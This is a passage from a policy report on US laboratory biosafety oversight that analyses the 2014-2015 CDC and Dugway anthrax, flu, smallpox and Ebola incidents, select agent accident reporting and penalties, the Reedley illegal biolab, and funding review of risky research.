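In 2014 the scientist was preparing proteins, and the written sterility procedure, which dated from 2006, covered only DNA. The scientist knew that colleagues always filtered anthrax DNA before moving it, but assumed that proteins did not need filtering because the *Brucella* team had not done it. CDC named the lack of an approved, written study plan as the main cause of the accident. The gap in the 2006 procedure is at least as instructive, because staff had already learned that killed anthrax samples could still contain live bacteria,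 but had applied the lesson only to DNA.

Security checks could not have prevented a mistake like this. According to CIDRAP, all employees in the BSL-3 laboratory had clearance for Tier 1 agents.

### A dangerous flu virus in the wrong culture

While CDC was finishing its anthrax report, its leaders learned of another accident, this one in the agency's influenza laboratories. On 17 January 2014 a scientist there had worked with a mild bird flu virus, H9N2, and with two strains of H5N1, which kills poultry and can cause severe disease in people. Good practice was to handle the mild virus first, then disinfect the safety cabinet before handling the H5N1 strains.

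That sequence takes at least an hour and a half. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) compared this with freezer and door records and found that the scientist had left 51 minutes after taking out the viruses, including time for a compulsory shower. The scientist admitted hurrying to a noon meeting but could not remember what had happened almost six months earlier, and had kept no written record of the procedure. A small amount of H5N1 had somehow entered the H9N2 culture.

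On 12 March CDC sent some of this culture to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory in Georgia for a vaccine study. Chickens there died, though the mild virus should not have killed them. The poultry laboratory found H5N1 in the culture and told the CDC team leader on 23 May, 126 days after the contamination. A test at CDC confirmed the finding the same day.

CDC's senior leaders did not learn of the accident for another 47 days. The team leader first worried about having wasted a colleague's resources, and then decided that the accident did not need reporting because the virus had never left suitable containment. Nobody warned a second CDC team that had the same virus culture. On 23 June that team asked about odd test results, and the head of the branch learned of the contamination. The division's director heard about it on 2 July. On 9 July the division reported the accident to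 CDC's select agent office, which notified FSAP, and senior leaders learned of it the same day.

FSAP required laboratories to report a release immediately but did not state in its guidance that an unauthorised transfer counted as one, so the team leader's interpretation was understandable. Still, CDC reasonably concluded that the leader should have told a supervisor about a contaminated shipment, whatever the select agent rules required.

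The branch had more than 500 documents in its quality management system, but no approved procedure for handling several flu strains in the laboratory on the same day. Before shipping cultures, staff tested them to confirm that they contained the intended virus, but did not check what else was in them. CDC's online training included practice scenarios on reporting, but none resembled this accident.

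No one is known to have been exposed. CDC and the poultry laboratory both handled the culture in facilities suitable for H5N1, at BSL-3 with additional protections.

### Smallpox vials on the NIH campus

In early July 2014, between the anthrax and influenza announcements, officials disclosed the discovery of six forgotten vials of smallpox virus in Food and Drug Administration storage on the NIH campus. The Scientist's *CDC Halts Hazardous Biomaterial Transfers* grouped the discovery with the two CDC accidents as three safety breaches in a month.

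An international agreement confines smallpox virus to two repositories approved by the World Health Organization, and American law requires any laboratory that holds it to register. Neither rule could work for the smallpox vials, because nobody knew they existed. The world had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and laboratories were then supposed to give up their stocks, so the vials had presumably gone unnoticed for more than thirty years.

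This case also shows a limit of FSAP inspectors' vial counts. An inspector who compares a freezer with its inventory can discover that a vial is missing, but will not find a forgotten vial in an unregistered cold room. Finding one requires a search of all storage, including rooms that are not supposed to contain anything dangerous. CDC later inventoried all its stored biological material. No known infections resulted from the vials.

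### The wrong Ebola tubes, December 2014

CDC's next mistake, in December 2014, was an early test of several reforms it had introduced after the earlier accidents. A team was studying whether mouth swabs could diagnose Ebola, which was then causing its largest outbreak on record, in West Africa. Each day, technicians in a BSL-4 laboratory took two swabs from each infected guinea pig. One went into a tube of liquid that kills the virus, for genetic testing in a BSL-2 laboratory. The other went into a tube that keeps the virus alive, and had to stay in BSL-4.

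The tubes of live virus and killed samples were the same size, and both liquids were clear. The live-virus tubes had blue caps and printed labels, but the caps were off while the swabs were in the tubes. On 22 December a technician who usually worked with a partner took the swabs alone and put the wrong set in the freezer. A second technician found the live-virus tubes where the killed samples should have been, did not notice the labels, and sealed the contents in a container for transfer. A scientist inspected the container from outside but could not tell the liquids apart. The second technician then processed the material in the BSL-2 laboratory, according to CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Ebola Virus* (2015).

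The next day the scientist noticed that the tubes in the freezer had no printed labels and immediately asked everyone to leave the BSL-2 laboratory. CDC's leaders knew within an hour of the discovery, according to the agency's *Lab Safety Report on Ebola Virus Transfer*.

PBS NewsHour's *CDC scientist possibly exposed to Ebola virus* (2014) noted that the *Washington Post* had reported as many as 12 scientists potentially exposed, while CDC reported one. CDC had identified everyone who entered the laboratory before its decontamination and judged that only the technician who handled the samples was at some risk, so the larger number may include people who were only in the room. The technician completed 21 days of monitoring without illness. The samples involved no longer existed, but scientists tested swabs from the working days before and after the accident and found no live virus.

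The staff followed a CDC-approved method for killing the virus, but they moved samples they had not treated. A new transfer certificate, which both sender and recipient had to sign, might have revealed the mistake, but the laboratory had not yet started using it for such transfers. The laboratory was also still installing cameras that would let a second person check critical steps.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

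The largest of the five failures came to light in May 2015. Dugway produced anthrax spores, treated them with gamma radiation, and sent them to laboratories as killed material for research on detecting biological threats. Some of the spores were still alive. GAO later counted 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015.

In July 2015 a Pentagon review panel found that live anthrax spores had gone to 86 outside laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. Investigators for the U.S. Army later reported a total of 194, in every American state and nine foreign countries, and traced the shipments to 17 batches. The total may have grown partly because investigators followed samples that recipients had passed on.

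Those 17 batches were just over half of the 33 that the Pentagon's reviewers could test at Dugway. According to an account of the review published by U.S. Forces Korea, Dugway and three other military laboratories had together irradiated 149 batches since 2003, 53 of which were no longer available for testing. Some of those 53 may also have contained live spores, so 17 is a minimum.

Each of the four laboratories had written its own protocol, and staff appear to have followed it. Inside Defense, a defence news service, reported that reviewers found weaknesses in the protocols' radiation dose, test for surviving anthrax, and precautions against contamination. Healio (2015) reported that there was no national standard for inactivating anthrax. An inspector who checked only whether staff were following their laboratory's procedures would therefore have found little to object to at Dugway.

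The test for survivors was especially unreliable. Deputy defence secretary Bob Work attributed this partly to the size of the batches and partly to the short time between irradiation and testing, according to Lincoln Daily News. Batch size matters because staff can test only part of a batch they intend to ship. If *k* spores survive and staff test a fraction *f* of the batch, the chance that the tested part contains none of them is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With four survivors, as in CDC's experiment, and a test of one-tenth of the batch, that chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With 40 survivors it falls to about 1.5%. The test is therefore likely to detect a treatment that left many spores alive, but it can easily miss one that left only a few.

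Timing matters because damaged spores may take days to recover and grow. CDC had the same problem in June 2014 and described it publicly the next month. It also promised to emphasize proven inactivation methods when it reviewed other laboratories' biosafety plans for FSAP. Dugway's shipments still continued into 2015.

The Army's own inquiry was harsher on managers than the Pentagon's review. It found a "culture of complacency" at Dugway and recommended considering discipline for a dozen current and former employees, Federal News Network reported. Commanders had played down earlier mishaps in their reports to headquarters, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Army report*. These findings are compatible with the earlier conclusion that staff followed their protocols, because a flawed protocol could have caused the shipments while complacent managers missed chances to discover the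 flaw. But the inquiry did not conclusively connect the managers' failures to the shipments.

### Why the rules did not prevent the accidents

| Case | Safeguard that existed | Why it failed | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax at CDC | Sterility checks and sign-off, adopted after the 2006 accident | They covered DNA only; staff used a treatment that nobody had validated for spores, and the check missed survivors | About a week |
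| H5N1 at CDC | Good practice for separating strains; duty to report releases | No approved written procedure or test for other strains; unclear guidance on reporting | 126 days, then 47 more to reach senior leaders |
| Smallpox vials at NIH | Limit of two repositories; registration and inventory | Nobody had listed the vials | Probably more than 30 years |
| Ebola at CDC | Approved inactivation method; new transfer certificate | Staff mixed up the tubes and did not complete the certificate | One day |
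| Anthrax from Dugway | The laboratory's own protocol for irradiation and testing | Staff followed it, but the radiation dose was too weak and the test missed survivors | Up to 12 years |

The select agent rules depended on somebody knowing what was in a container, and in all five cases nobody did. Once staff believed they had killed the anthrax, they stopped applying the rules for live agents. Staff at CDC's influenza laboratory sent the contaminated culture with a permit for the mild virus because they thought the package contained nothing else. In both cases, a reliable test of the contents would have helped, but careful compliance with the transfer rules would not have.

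Inactivation is therefore an important weak point in a licensing system. It moves material from heavy to light regulation, often based on a test that the laboratory designed and ran itself.

### What the absence of illness proves

Defenders of the laboratories can point out that no known infection or outside spread followed any of the five accidents. *Relax about the Anthrax* (Mauroni, 2015) expresses this view in its title. Dugway's record is the best evidence for it. If the 575 shipments were independent trials with the same risk, having no infections would imply, with 95% confidence, a risk below about 0.5% per shipment. The shipments came from only 17 batches, so they were not really independent, but the record still suggests that small numbers of surviving spores are unlikely to infect people in laboratories.

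The defence is much weaker for pathogens that spread between people. People do not normally catch anthrax from each other, so an infected worker would probably have been the only victim. GAO recounts an error similar to CDC's in China in 2004, when two researchers were exposed to incompletely inactivated samples of the SARS virus and passed the disease to others, causing several infections and one death.

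The Dugway shipments created a biosecurity problem as well as a risk of accidental infection, because recipients who believed the anthrax was dead had little reason to guard it or keep track of it. Richard Ebright, a biologist and longstanding critic of laboratory oversight, told National Geographic (2016) that each shipment gave its recipient a seed stock of virulent anthrax. No evidence has emerged that anyone misused it.

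### The reforms and the evidence that they worked

On 11 July 2014 CDC stopped all transfers of biological material out of its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, and said it would resume them one laboratory at a time. It appointed a single director of laboratory safety, set up internal and external advisory groups, and reviewed its methods for inactivating dangerous organisms. Frieden admitted to Congress that CDC had responded to individual accidents in earlier years without addressing the broader pattern.

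The Ebola accident five months later gives mixed evidence about these reforms. Reporting was far better, since leaders heard within an hour instead of after 47 days. But this was only one case, and staff are more likely to report an Ebola accident than a contaminated flu culture. The inactivation reform also seems to have worked, because the team had an approved method and used it.

Other reforms had mostly not been put into practice. The Ebola team had not implemented the transfer certificate. In July, CDC had named the lack of an approved, complete study plan as the main cause of the anthrax accident and had promised formal review of new select agent protocols. But it still did not require approval of such a plan, and in December the Ebola team was working without one. CDC reasonably said that full use of the certificate and second checks "may have had the potential" to make the accident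 less likely.

The Defense Department stopped shipping inactivated anthrax on 23 July 2015 and planned to develop common procedures with CDC. Amesh Adalja, a physician at a health security centre, told National Geographic that the department's review was hard-hitting and appropriately thorough. Ebright considered the department's commitments inadequate and wanted a criminal investigation. The DoD Inspector General found that the problems went beyond Dugway. Military laboratories had used protocols that nobody had validated for their purpose, inspections were irregular or absent, and the department did not check that the problems it had closed stayed fixed.

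Gaps in written policy were common across the government. In March 2016 GAO reported on 8 departments and 15 agencies with high-containment laboratories. It found that the policies of 5 of the departments and 9 of the agencies left out at least one key element, such as incident reporting, inventory control or inspections.

GAO's study of inactivation, published in August 2016, is the most useful evidence on how common such failures were. Congress had asked for it two weeks before the discovery at Dugway, according to a statement at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2016). When GAO asked, FSAP knew of 10 incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to inactivate a select agent completely. GAO found another 11, which FSAP then confirmed, and concluded that nobody knew the true total.

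FSAP had missed these cases partly because its reporting form had no question about whether an accident involved failed inactivation. Without that information, the programme could not study the causes of these failures or write good guidance on preventing them. Laboratories also disagreed about what counted as a validated method, so some tested their methods much more rigorously than others. FSAP was also inconsistent in how it treated incidents, referring those at various laboratories for further investigation but not two that occurred in 2014 at its own parent department. It had no written criteria for deciding which cases to refer, which was a problem whether or not anyone intended favouritism.

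The government eventually carried out all of GAO's recommendations from this study. FSAP defined inactivation in its regulations in January 2017 and issued guidance on validating it that March. It added "inactivation failure" to its reporting form in November 2017 and adopted criteria and procedures for enforcement in 2017 and 2018. In November 2020 CDC and NIH added an appendix on inactivation to their biosafety manual, including advice on tracking inactivated samples after shipment.

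These changes address specific causes of the accidents, and better validation should make failures rarer. But GAO closed its recommendations because agencies had written the rules and guidance, and their existence does not show how often inactivation still fails. The revised form lets FSAP count the failures that laboratories notice and report, but not the total number of inactivations, which it would need to calculate a failure rate. Independent tests of samples that laboratories had already declared inactivated would help estimate that rate.

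## Accident reporting and penalties

Inspectors visit even a frequently inspected laboratory on only a few days a year. The rest of the time, FSAP relies on laboratories to report their own accidents and on penalties to deter them from breaking the rules. But penalties can undermine reporting, because a laboratory that expects to be punished has a reason not to report an accident.

### What a laboratory must report

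The select agent rules require reports of thefts, losses and releases. A theft is the unauthorised taking of a select agent, and a loss is a failure to account for one. A release is an event that exposes someone at work to the agent or lets it past the primary containment barriers. The Federal Select Agent Program's examples of releases include needle-sticks, bites from infected animals, spills outside a safety cabinet and failures of protective clothing.

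Whoever discovers the event must report it to FSAP immediately and send a written form within seven days. For a theft or loss, they must also tell law enforcement, even if the material is later found.

This duty also applies to unregistered hospital and diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample. The laboratory must destroy the sample, send it to a registered laboratory, or register in order to keep it. People who come across a select agent unexpectedly, as with the smallpox vials of 2014, currently report it on the form for thefts, losses and releases, which was not designed for discoveries. CDC and APHIS have proposed a separate form for these cases.

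Staff who do not trust their employer to report can contact the inspectors general of the two parent departments in confidence. The inspectors general have received at most five such reports in any year since 2015, and only one in 2024, although almost 9,000 people had access to select agents. Staff may have had little to complain about, not known about the system, or feared that colleagues would recognise them.

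### What the duty leaves out

The reporting duty applies only to listed agents. HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium are not on the list, so a laboratory that accidentally infects an employee with either one does not have to tell FSAP.

Other rules cover some of these accidents. Institutions that follow the NIH Guidelines must report significant accidents involving recombinant or synthetic genetic material to NIH. Most private employers must report work-related deaths to the federal workplace safety agency within eight hours, and work-related hospital admissions within 24. But a privately funded company that works with an unlisted, unmodified pathogen may have no federal duty to report an exposure unless somebody becomes seriously ill.

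Exempt strains also fall outside the duty. In September 2009 a researcher at the University of Chicago died after infection with a weakened strain of the plague bacterium, which was exempt from the select agent rules because it does not normally cause serious disease. The researcher had an undiagnosed condition that overloads the body with iron, which probably allowed the strain to thrive despite its reduced ability to collect iron. The programme can still state that no laboratory worker has died from select agent work in a regulated laboratory since 2003, because that statement does not cover exempt strains.

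### Who sends the reports

Congress receives a report every year on thefts, losses and releases. Judicial Watch, a conservative group that uses freedom of information law to obtain government records, published the figures for 2019. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report gives the figures for 2024.

| Reports to FSAP | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 219 | 273 |
| Losses | 13 | 9 |
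| Thefts | 0 | 0 |
| Illnesses resulting from a release | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 273 release reports in 2024 came from outside high-security laboratories. Unregistered laboratories submitted 190 and registered ones submitted 83. Employers provided medical checks or treatment to 945 people after releases, and 876 of them, or 93%, were at unregistered laboratories.

A typical case probably begins with a patient with an unexplained fever. Hospital staff grow bacteria from the patient's blood on an open bench, as they would for any common infection. Some days later a specialist laboratory identifies *Brucella*, and everybody who worked near the sample counts as possibly exposed. Judicial Watch obtained a breakdown of causes for one year that is consistent with this. Of the 193 causes listed, 138 involved work with an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment, ten were needle-sticks or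 similar injuries, and four were escaped animals.

Registered laboratories often reported very minor events. FSAP agreed that 42 of the 273 releases posed little or no risk of exposing anybody, and the other figures imply that all 42 came from registered laboratories. That is about half of their 83 reports. This is encouraging, because a laboratory that reports trivial events is less likely to hide serious ones.

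According to the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping problems. For example, staff had used up or destroyed an agent without updating the inventory. In the other case, a laboratory recovered the material. FSAP still referred all nine to the FBI.

The lack of recorded thefts is good evidence that thieves have not been removing containers from registered laboratories. It is much weaker evidence about employees with authorised access, whom the FBI came to regard as the likely source of the 2001 anthrax letters. Microbes multiply, so someone could take a small sample and grow more, and a complete set of vials does not prove that nobody has done so.

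### Whether a higher count is bad news

Reports of releases rose by 25% between 2019 and 2024. If the reports were independent of each other, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time, so something probably changed.

The large share of reports from unregistered laboratories suggests another possible explanation besides more accidents or better reporting: more patients may have arrived with these infections. Laboratories notified FSAP of 1,484 identifications of select agents in 2024, 820 of them in samples from people. In a year with more brucellosis, more hospital staff will handle *Brucella* before anyone has identified it, even if laboratories are as careful as before.

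The totals don't show which of these explanations is right, but figures on severity would help. Staff are much less likely to overlook a needle-stick with a dangerous virus than a small spill, so if reporting improved, reports of minor accidents should rise much faster than reports of serious ones. If laboratories became more dangerous, both should rise. The programme could test this by publishing yearly counts of reports by severity, separately for registered and unregistered laboratories.

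Officials who treat a higher count of reported accidents as a failure may also make the data worse. A laboratory director who has to explain every increase will soon look for reasons not to report doubtful events.

### What two years without an illness can show

Laboratories reported 492 releases in 2019 and 2024 combined, and none caused a reported illness. If each release has the same chance *p* of making somebody ill, the chance of no illness in 492 releases is (1 − *p*)⁴⁹², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which gives the approximate 95% upper bound after *n* trials with no cases:

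upper bound ≈ 3/*n* = 3/492 ≈ 0.6% per report

At 250 reports a year, a 0.6% risk of illness per report would mean about 1.5 illnesses a year, so the record is compatible with an average of anywhere from zero to about 1.5.

The number of reports has almost no effect on this calculation's upper bound for illnesses per year. Two years without an illness would be consistent with an average of up to about 1.5 illnesses a year, whether laboratories had filed 50 reports or 5,000. A large number of reports makes the risk per report look small, but only more years without an illness can lower the annual bound.

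The bound also assumes that releases are independent and similar. The first assumption fails if one patient's sample passes through several laboratories and each sends a report. The second is wrong because releases range from plant diseases that cannot infect people to Ebola, and many low-risk events can conceal a high risk in a few. For instance, ten needle-sticks without an illness would be consistent with a risk of up to 26% each.

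The third assumption is that the reports are complete, and the CDC influenza accident and GAO's work on inactivation both give reasons to doubt it. The bound also describes the risk to people who received medical care. Some of the 945 people in 2024 took preventive antibiotics, and the risk without antibiotics could be higher.

A record of 492 releases is too small to rule out rare outbreaks. If one release in a thousand started an outbreak, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in 492 releases, yet at 250 releases a year the country could expect one about every four years. The longer record is more reassuring. The programme reports no illness among the general public from regulated select agent work since it began in 2003. Applying the rule of three to the 22 years to the end of 2024 gives an upper bound of about 0.14 events a year, or one every seven years. That bound covers only how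 often an outbreak might happen, not how many people would die in one.

### The ladder of sanctions

When inspectors find serious problems, FSAP can choose among several responses of increasing severity.

| Response | When it applies | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | Serious or repeated problems that pose no imminent risk; the laboratory joins voluntarily | Two laboratories, one of them new |
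| Suspension of all or part of a registration | A danger to health or safety; lasts until the laboratory fixes it | None |
| Revocation | The most serious cases, or repeated failure to comply | None |
| Civil fine | After referral to an inspector general or to APHIS's enforcement office | One referral to APHIS; none to the health department's inspector general |
| Criminal prosecution | Possible crimes, which FSAP passes to the FBI | 14 security matters passed on |

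The 14 matters that went to the FBI were mostly minor. Nine were the losses, and the others included a suspicious email and a trespasser who never reached the registered rooms. The one referral to APHIS concerned inventory and records.

The law allows substantial penalties. The 2002 bioterrorism act authorizes civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, before adjustment for inflation. A person who knowingly possesses a select agent without registration can go to prison for up to five years.

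FSAP has seldom used its more severe enforcement measures. By 2016, when the programme covered some 300 entities, it had suspended or revoked about ten registrations, fewer than one a year since 2003. Referrals for possible fines have ranged from none to seven a year since 2015.

Corrective plans can also be slow. One of the two plans open in 2024 had begun in 2020. Such a long plan may reflect an expensive building repair, but it also shows that a laboratory can keep its registration for years while it works to fix systemic problems.

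Fines make little sense for government laboratories, because they only move public money from one account to another. FSAP instead refers those laboratories to their own department's inspector general. Five of the eight entities with BSL-4 laboratories in 2024 were federal, so for most of them the main practical threat is suspension.

### A fine in Texas and a suspension in Maryland

The best-known fine followed an infection that Texas A&M University did not report, though the rules required it to. In February 2006 a researcher there was exposed to *Brucella* while cleaning equipment and later became ill with brucellosis. Blood tests that year also suggested that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, another select agent, and the university did not report those results either.

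FSAP learned of the brucellosis case in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, asked for the university's records under Texas law. CDC stopped all the university's select agent work that June, and investigators found further violations, including unauthorised access to agents. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, the programme's largest penalty at the time.

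The penalty was large enough for other universities to notice, and much of the case concerned concealment. Punishing concealment is sensible because a laboratory can avoid the penalty by reporting promptly. But FSAP did not discover the violation on its own. If the watchdog group had not asked, the illness might never have entered the national figures, and 2006 might have looked safer than it was.

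In July 2019, CDC ordered the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stop its work with select agents such as Ebola virus, after an inspection in June. A flood in May 2018 had ruined the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's wastewater, and the laboratory had changed to a chemical system that required new procedures. The inspectors found that staff did not always follow those procedures. They also found mechanical faults and leaks, though the leaks were inside the laboratory.

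The Army said that no dangerous material had escaped and that nobody outside was at risk. The laboratory resumed part of its work in November 2019 and the rest in the spring of 2020. The country lost, for most of a year, much of the output of one of its few maximum-containment research centres, including work on vaccines and treatments. Regulators suspended the Fort Detrick laboratory before any known infection, even though losses like this may make them reluctant to suspend an important laboratory. The suspension is the best evidence that FSAP can enforce its rules against a powerful federal body.

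### Two readings of few penalties

One explanation for the small number of penalties is that laboratories mostly comply. Several facts support this: registered laboratories report even trivial releases, the 2024 losses were bookkeeping problems or recovered material, and the average number of departures per inspection fell between 2019 and 2023. Most laboratories also have a strong interest in correcting problems before FSAP suspends them. A regulator that gets problems fixed this way will rightly impose few penalties.

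The other explanation is that enforcement is weak. Inspectors recorded about 690 departures a year from 2019 to 2023, while the programme never made more than seven referrals in a year, which is at most about one for every hundred departures. Many departures are surely minor, but FSAP does not publish the outcome of each serious one. The older figures are especially hard to defend because GAO found that the programme lacked criteria for referrals until 2017, so officials could have treated similar cases differently without anybody noticing.

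The evidence for good routine compliance at registered laboratories is stronger than the evidence for lax enforcement. Inspectors do find problems and can act on serious ones, as they did at Fort Detrick. Oversight is weaker when a laboratory wants to hide a problem. Texas A&M concealed an illness for about a year, and it came to light only because of an outsider's request.

More fines could discourage laboratories from reporting accidents, so they would not necessarily help. Laboratories have a better incentive to report if regulators treat promptly reported accidents lightly and punish concealment heavily. This works only if someone has a realistic chance of discovering concealed accidents.

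### The secrecy of accident records

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. The 2002 act bars federal agencies from disclosing notices of theft, loss or release under freedom of information law, along with registration records that would identify who holds a particular agent. CDC cited national security in 2019 when it declined to explain the Fort Detrick suspension.

National totals were also hard to find for years. FSAP published its first annual report on 30 June 2016, about thirteen years after the programme began (CDC, *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released*, 2016). Congress had received earlier reports with totals, and CDC (2017) released 38 pages of them, in full or in part, after the operator of a website that collects government documents requested them. The earliest covered February 2003 to December 2006. Judicial Watch also obtained the Federal Select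 Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021), which covers 2020, by requesting it.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a public list of which laboratory holds which pathogen could help a thief, and a detailed account of a security failure could help even more. The argument for secrecy is weaker for accidents. A report could tell the public the cause, severity and consequences of a needle-stick without revealing where it happened or which agent the laboratory keeps. Other laboratories could also learn from such reports, and the Dugway case suggests they need to.

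Because FSAP's annual reports do not name laboratories, people living near a laboratory also cannot use them to find out whether it has reported one release in ten years or twenty in one year. The Texas A&M case came to light partly because the university was a state institution, subject to a state public records law. No such law would have supported a request to a private company.

### The unlicensed laboratory in Reedley

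All of these arrangements depend on the authorities knowing that a laboratory exists. In late 2022, a city code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory, which held about 1,000 genetically altered mice, according to a letter by the local congressman, Jim Costa, included in a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

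ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reports that CDC later counted at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV and tuberculosis, and that a freezer was labelled "Ebola". HIV and tuberculosis are not on the select agent list, so the company did not need FSAP's permission to keep them. Ebola virus is a Tier 1 agent, and holding it without registration would have been a crime, but the label does not prove that the freezer contained it.

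Outsiders had seen these materials earlier, at the company's previous building in Fresno. A customer had sued the company, Universal Meditech, over its COVID-19 tests, and in mid-2022 a court-ordered inspection of the building found refrigerators with pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, reports that the company then moved to Reedley and changed its name. A private lawsuit led to the discovery in Fresno and a garden hose led to the one in Reedley, and no biosafety regulator had a part in either.

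The federal response was poor, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee reported that the FBI declined to investigate, and that CDC staff hung up on local officials several times and came only after Costa intervened. CDC identified the agents from labels on vials and refused to test samples or examine unlabelled vials, even when the city offered to pay.

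The committee mistakenly argued that CDC should have tested samples labelled "COVID" because the SARS virus is a select agent. COVID-19 is caused by a different virus, which is not on the select agent list, although certain hybrids of the two viruses are. The committee's complaint about unlabelled vials is much stronger, because without tests nobody could rule out a listed agent.

The U.S. Attorney's Office, by contrast, states that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), CDC and FBI concluded that the animals and pathogens came from a failed attempt to make COVID-19 tests and posed no risk to humans. The explanation for their presence is plausible, since a company developing diagnostic tests may need samples of many diseases. The claim of no risk is harder to accept if the committee is right about the lack of testing. The company's staff also included former supermarket workers and telemarketers,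 who were unlikely to know how to store infectious material safely.

In May 2026, a jury convicted the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, on all 12 counts. The counts covered fraud in the sale of more than a million COVID-19 tests, the distribution of substandard and mislabelled devices, and a false statement to the FDA. Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, told ABC30 that none of them concerned the pathogens. Each fraud count carries up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for holding a select agent without registration.

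The case has moved slowly since then. In October, Zhu's lawyers asked for a new trial. The court scheduled a hearing on that motion for 16 November and sentencing for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). State health officials were due to clear the building on 9 November, almost four years after the lab was discovered, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

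Early in 2026, police searched a house in Las Vegas and removed items, some of which may have left California before officials closed the Reedley site. Investigators suggested that the material in the garage was left over from Reedley or from an abandoned plan to open a medical laboratory in Las Vegas. Documents obtained by the local television station KTNV name the owner of the house as David He, a name that Zhu has used. Zhu's lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that Zhu had been in custody for three years and was not involved in any laboratory there.

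In the resulting federal case, prosecutors charged the property manager with illegal possession of a firearm, again not a biological offense. They then asked the court to dismiss the complaint after reviewing further evidence, as *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation* (2026) reports.

A licence requirement covering all hazardous pathogens, like Canada's, would have made the Reedley laboratory illegal from its first day. It might not have stopped the laboratory from opening, because a man who gave the FDA a false name would probably not have applied for a licence. But prosecutors could have charged him with possessing the pathogens without a licence, and city officials could have called a regulator with a clear duty to respond.

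## Review of dangerous research before it is funded

Inspections and accident reports concern laboratories that already hold a pathogen. Funding review happens earlier, while an experiment is still a proposal and easy to change. It mainly covers experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous and dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results somebody could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

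### From the scientist to the funder

Suppose a university virologist wants to study how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The virologist first decides whether the rules cover the plan. If they do, a university committee weighs the risks against the benefits and may ask for changes, such as a weakened strain or stricter containment. The funding agency then reads the proposal and the committee's findings, and decides whether to fund the work, ask for further changes or turn it down. Some proposals for reviewing AI models before release follow a similar order.

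The virologist's own answer matters most, because a committee cannot review a project that nobody has flagged. The agency's staff may catch some omissions, so

share of risky projects reviewed = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

where *s* is the share that scientists flag and *c* is the share of the rest that the agency catches. If scientists flagged 60% and the agency caught half of the others, 80% would get a review. In practice *c* is probably lowest for the hard cases, since the agency's staff rely on a description that the applicant wrote and apply the same definition.

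Scientists can innocently fail to flag a project, because nobody knows in advance exactly what an experiment will produce. But they also have a reason not to flag one, since a review can delay a grant by months. The vaguely worded proposals that Gillum described would be one way to avoid review.

Reviewers also have conflicts of interest. Committee members work alongside the applicant, although colleagues are also the people most likely to know whether the applicant's laboratory is careful. Universities receive overhead payments with their federal grants. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against this kind of research, accuses institutions of countersigning dangerous proposals in the hope of collecting those payments, but he gives no figures. Funding agencies have a milder conflict of interest, because they designed the research programmes that the proposals would advance.

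A funder also has no power over research it doesn't fund. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that federal policies and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research. A company could often pay for an experiment that NIH had refused to support, unless the agent was on FSAP's list.

### Biosafety committees

The oldest part of this system dates from 1976, when NIH published its first guidelines on genetic engineering. Scientists had voluntarily paused some experiments two years earlier to consider the risks. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must have an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom have no other connection with the institution. Members may not take part in approving their own projects.

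These committees mainly decide whether the containment suits the experiment. The NIH Guidelines do not require them to judge whether somebody could misuse the results or to review work with unmodified pathogens, though many institutions ask them to do more.

Outsiders have had little evidence of how strict the committees are. In June 2025 NIH began publishing the names of the committees' members and expecting institutions to post meeting minutes, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes. The minutes could show how often a committee rejects a proposal or requires changes to one, which would be a good first measure of whether its review is more than a formality.

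NIH also wants to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) introduced a draft policy in August that would cover all biohazards while removing "red tape for low-risk research". The additions would include toxins, prions and natural agents that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). Each institution would have to promise in writing to comply, and NIH would have to approve that promise every four years. The draft would greatly widen coverage within NIH-supported institutions, but compliance would still be a condition of funding. NIH was still considering the draft in late November.

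### The bird flu experiments

In 2011 two research groups, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had paid for both projects. No US rule required anyone to assess the work's potential for misuse before it began, so the argument over that risk started when the groups tried to publish.

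In December 2011 the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the Wisconsin and Rotterdam groups and two journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The researchers stopped their experiments in January 2012 for what they said would be 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. After reading revised manuscripts in March 2012, the board supported full publication of the Wisconsin paper unanimously and of the Rotterdam paper by 12 votes to 6. Both papers were published that spring and summer.

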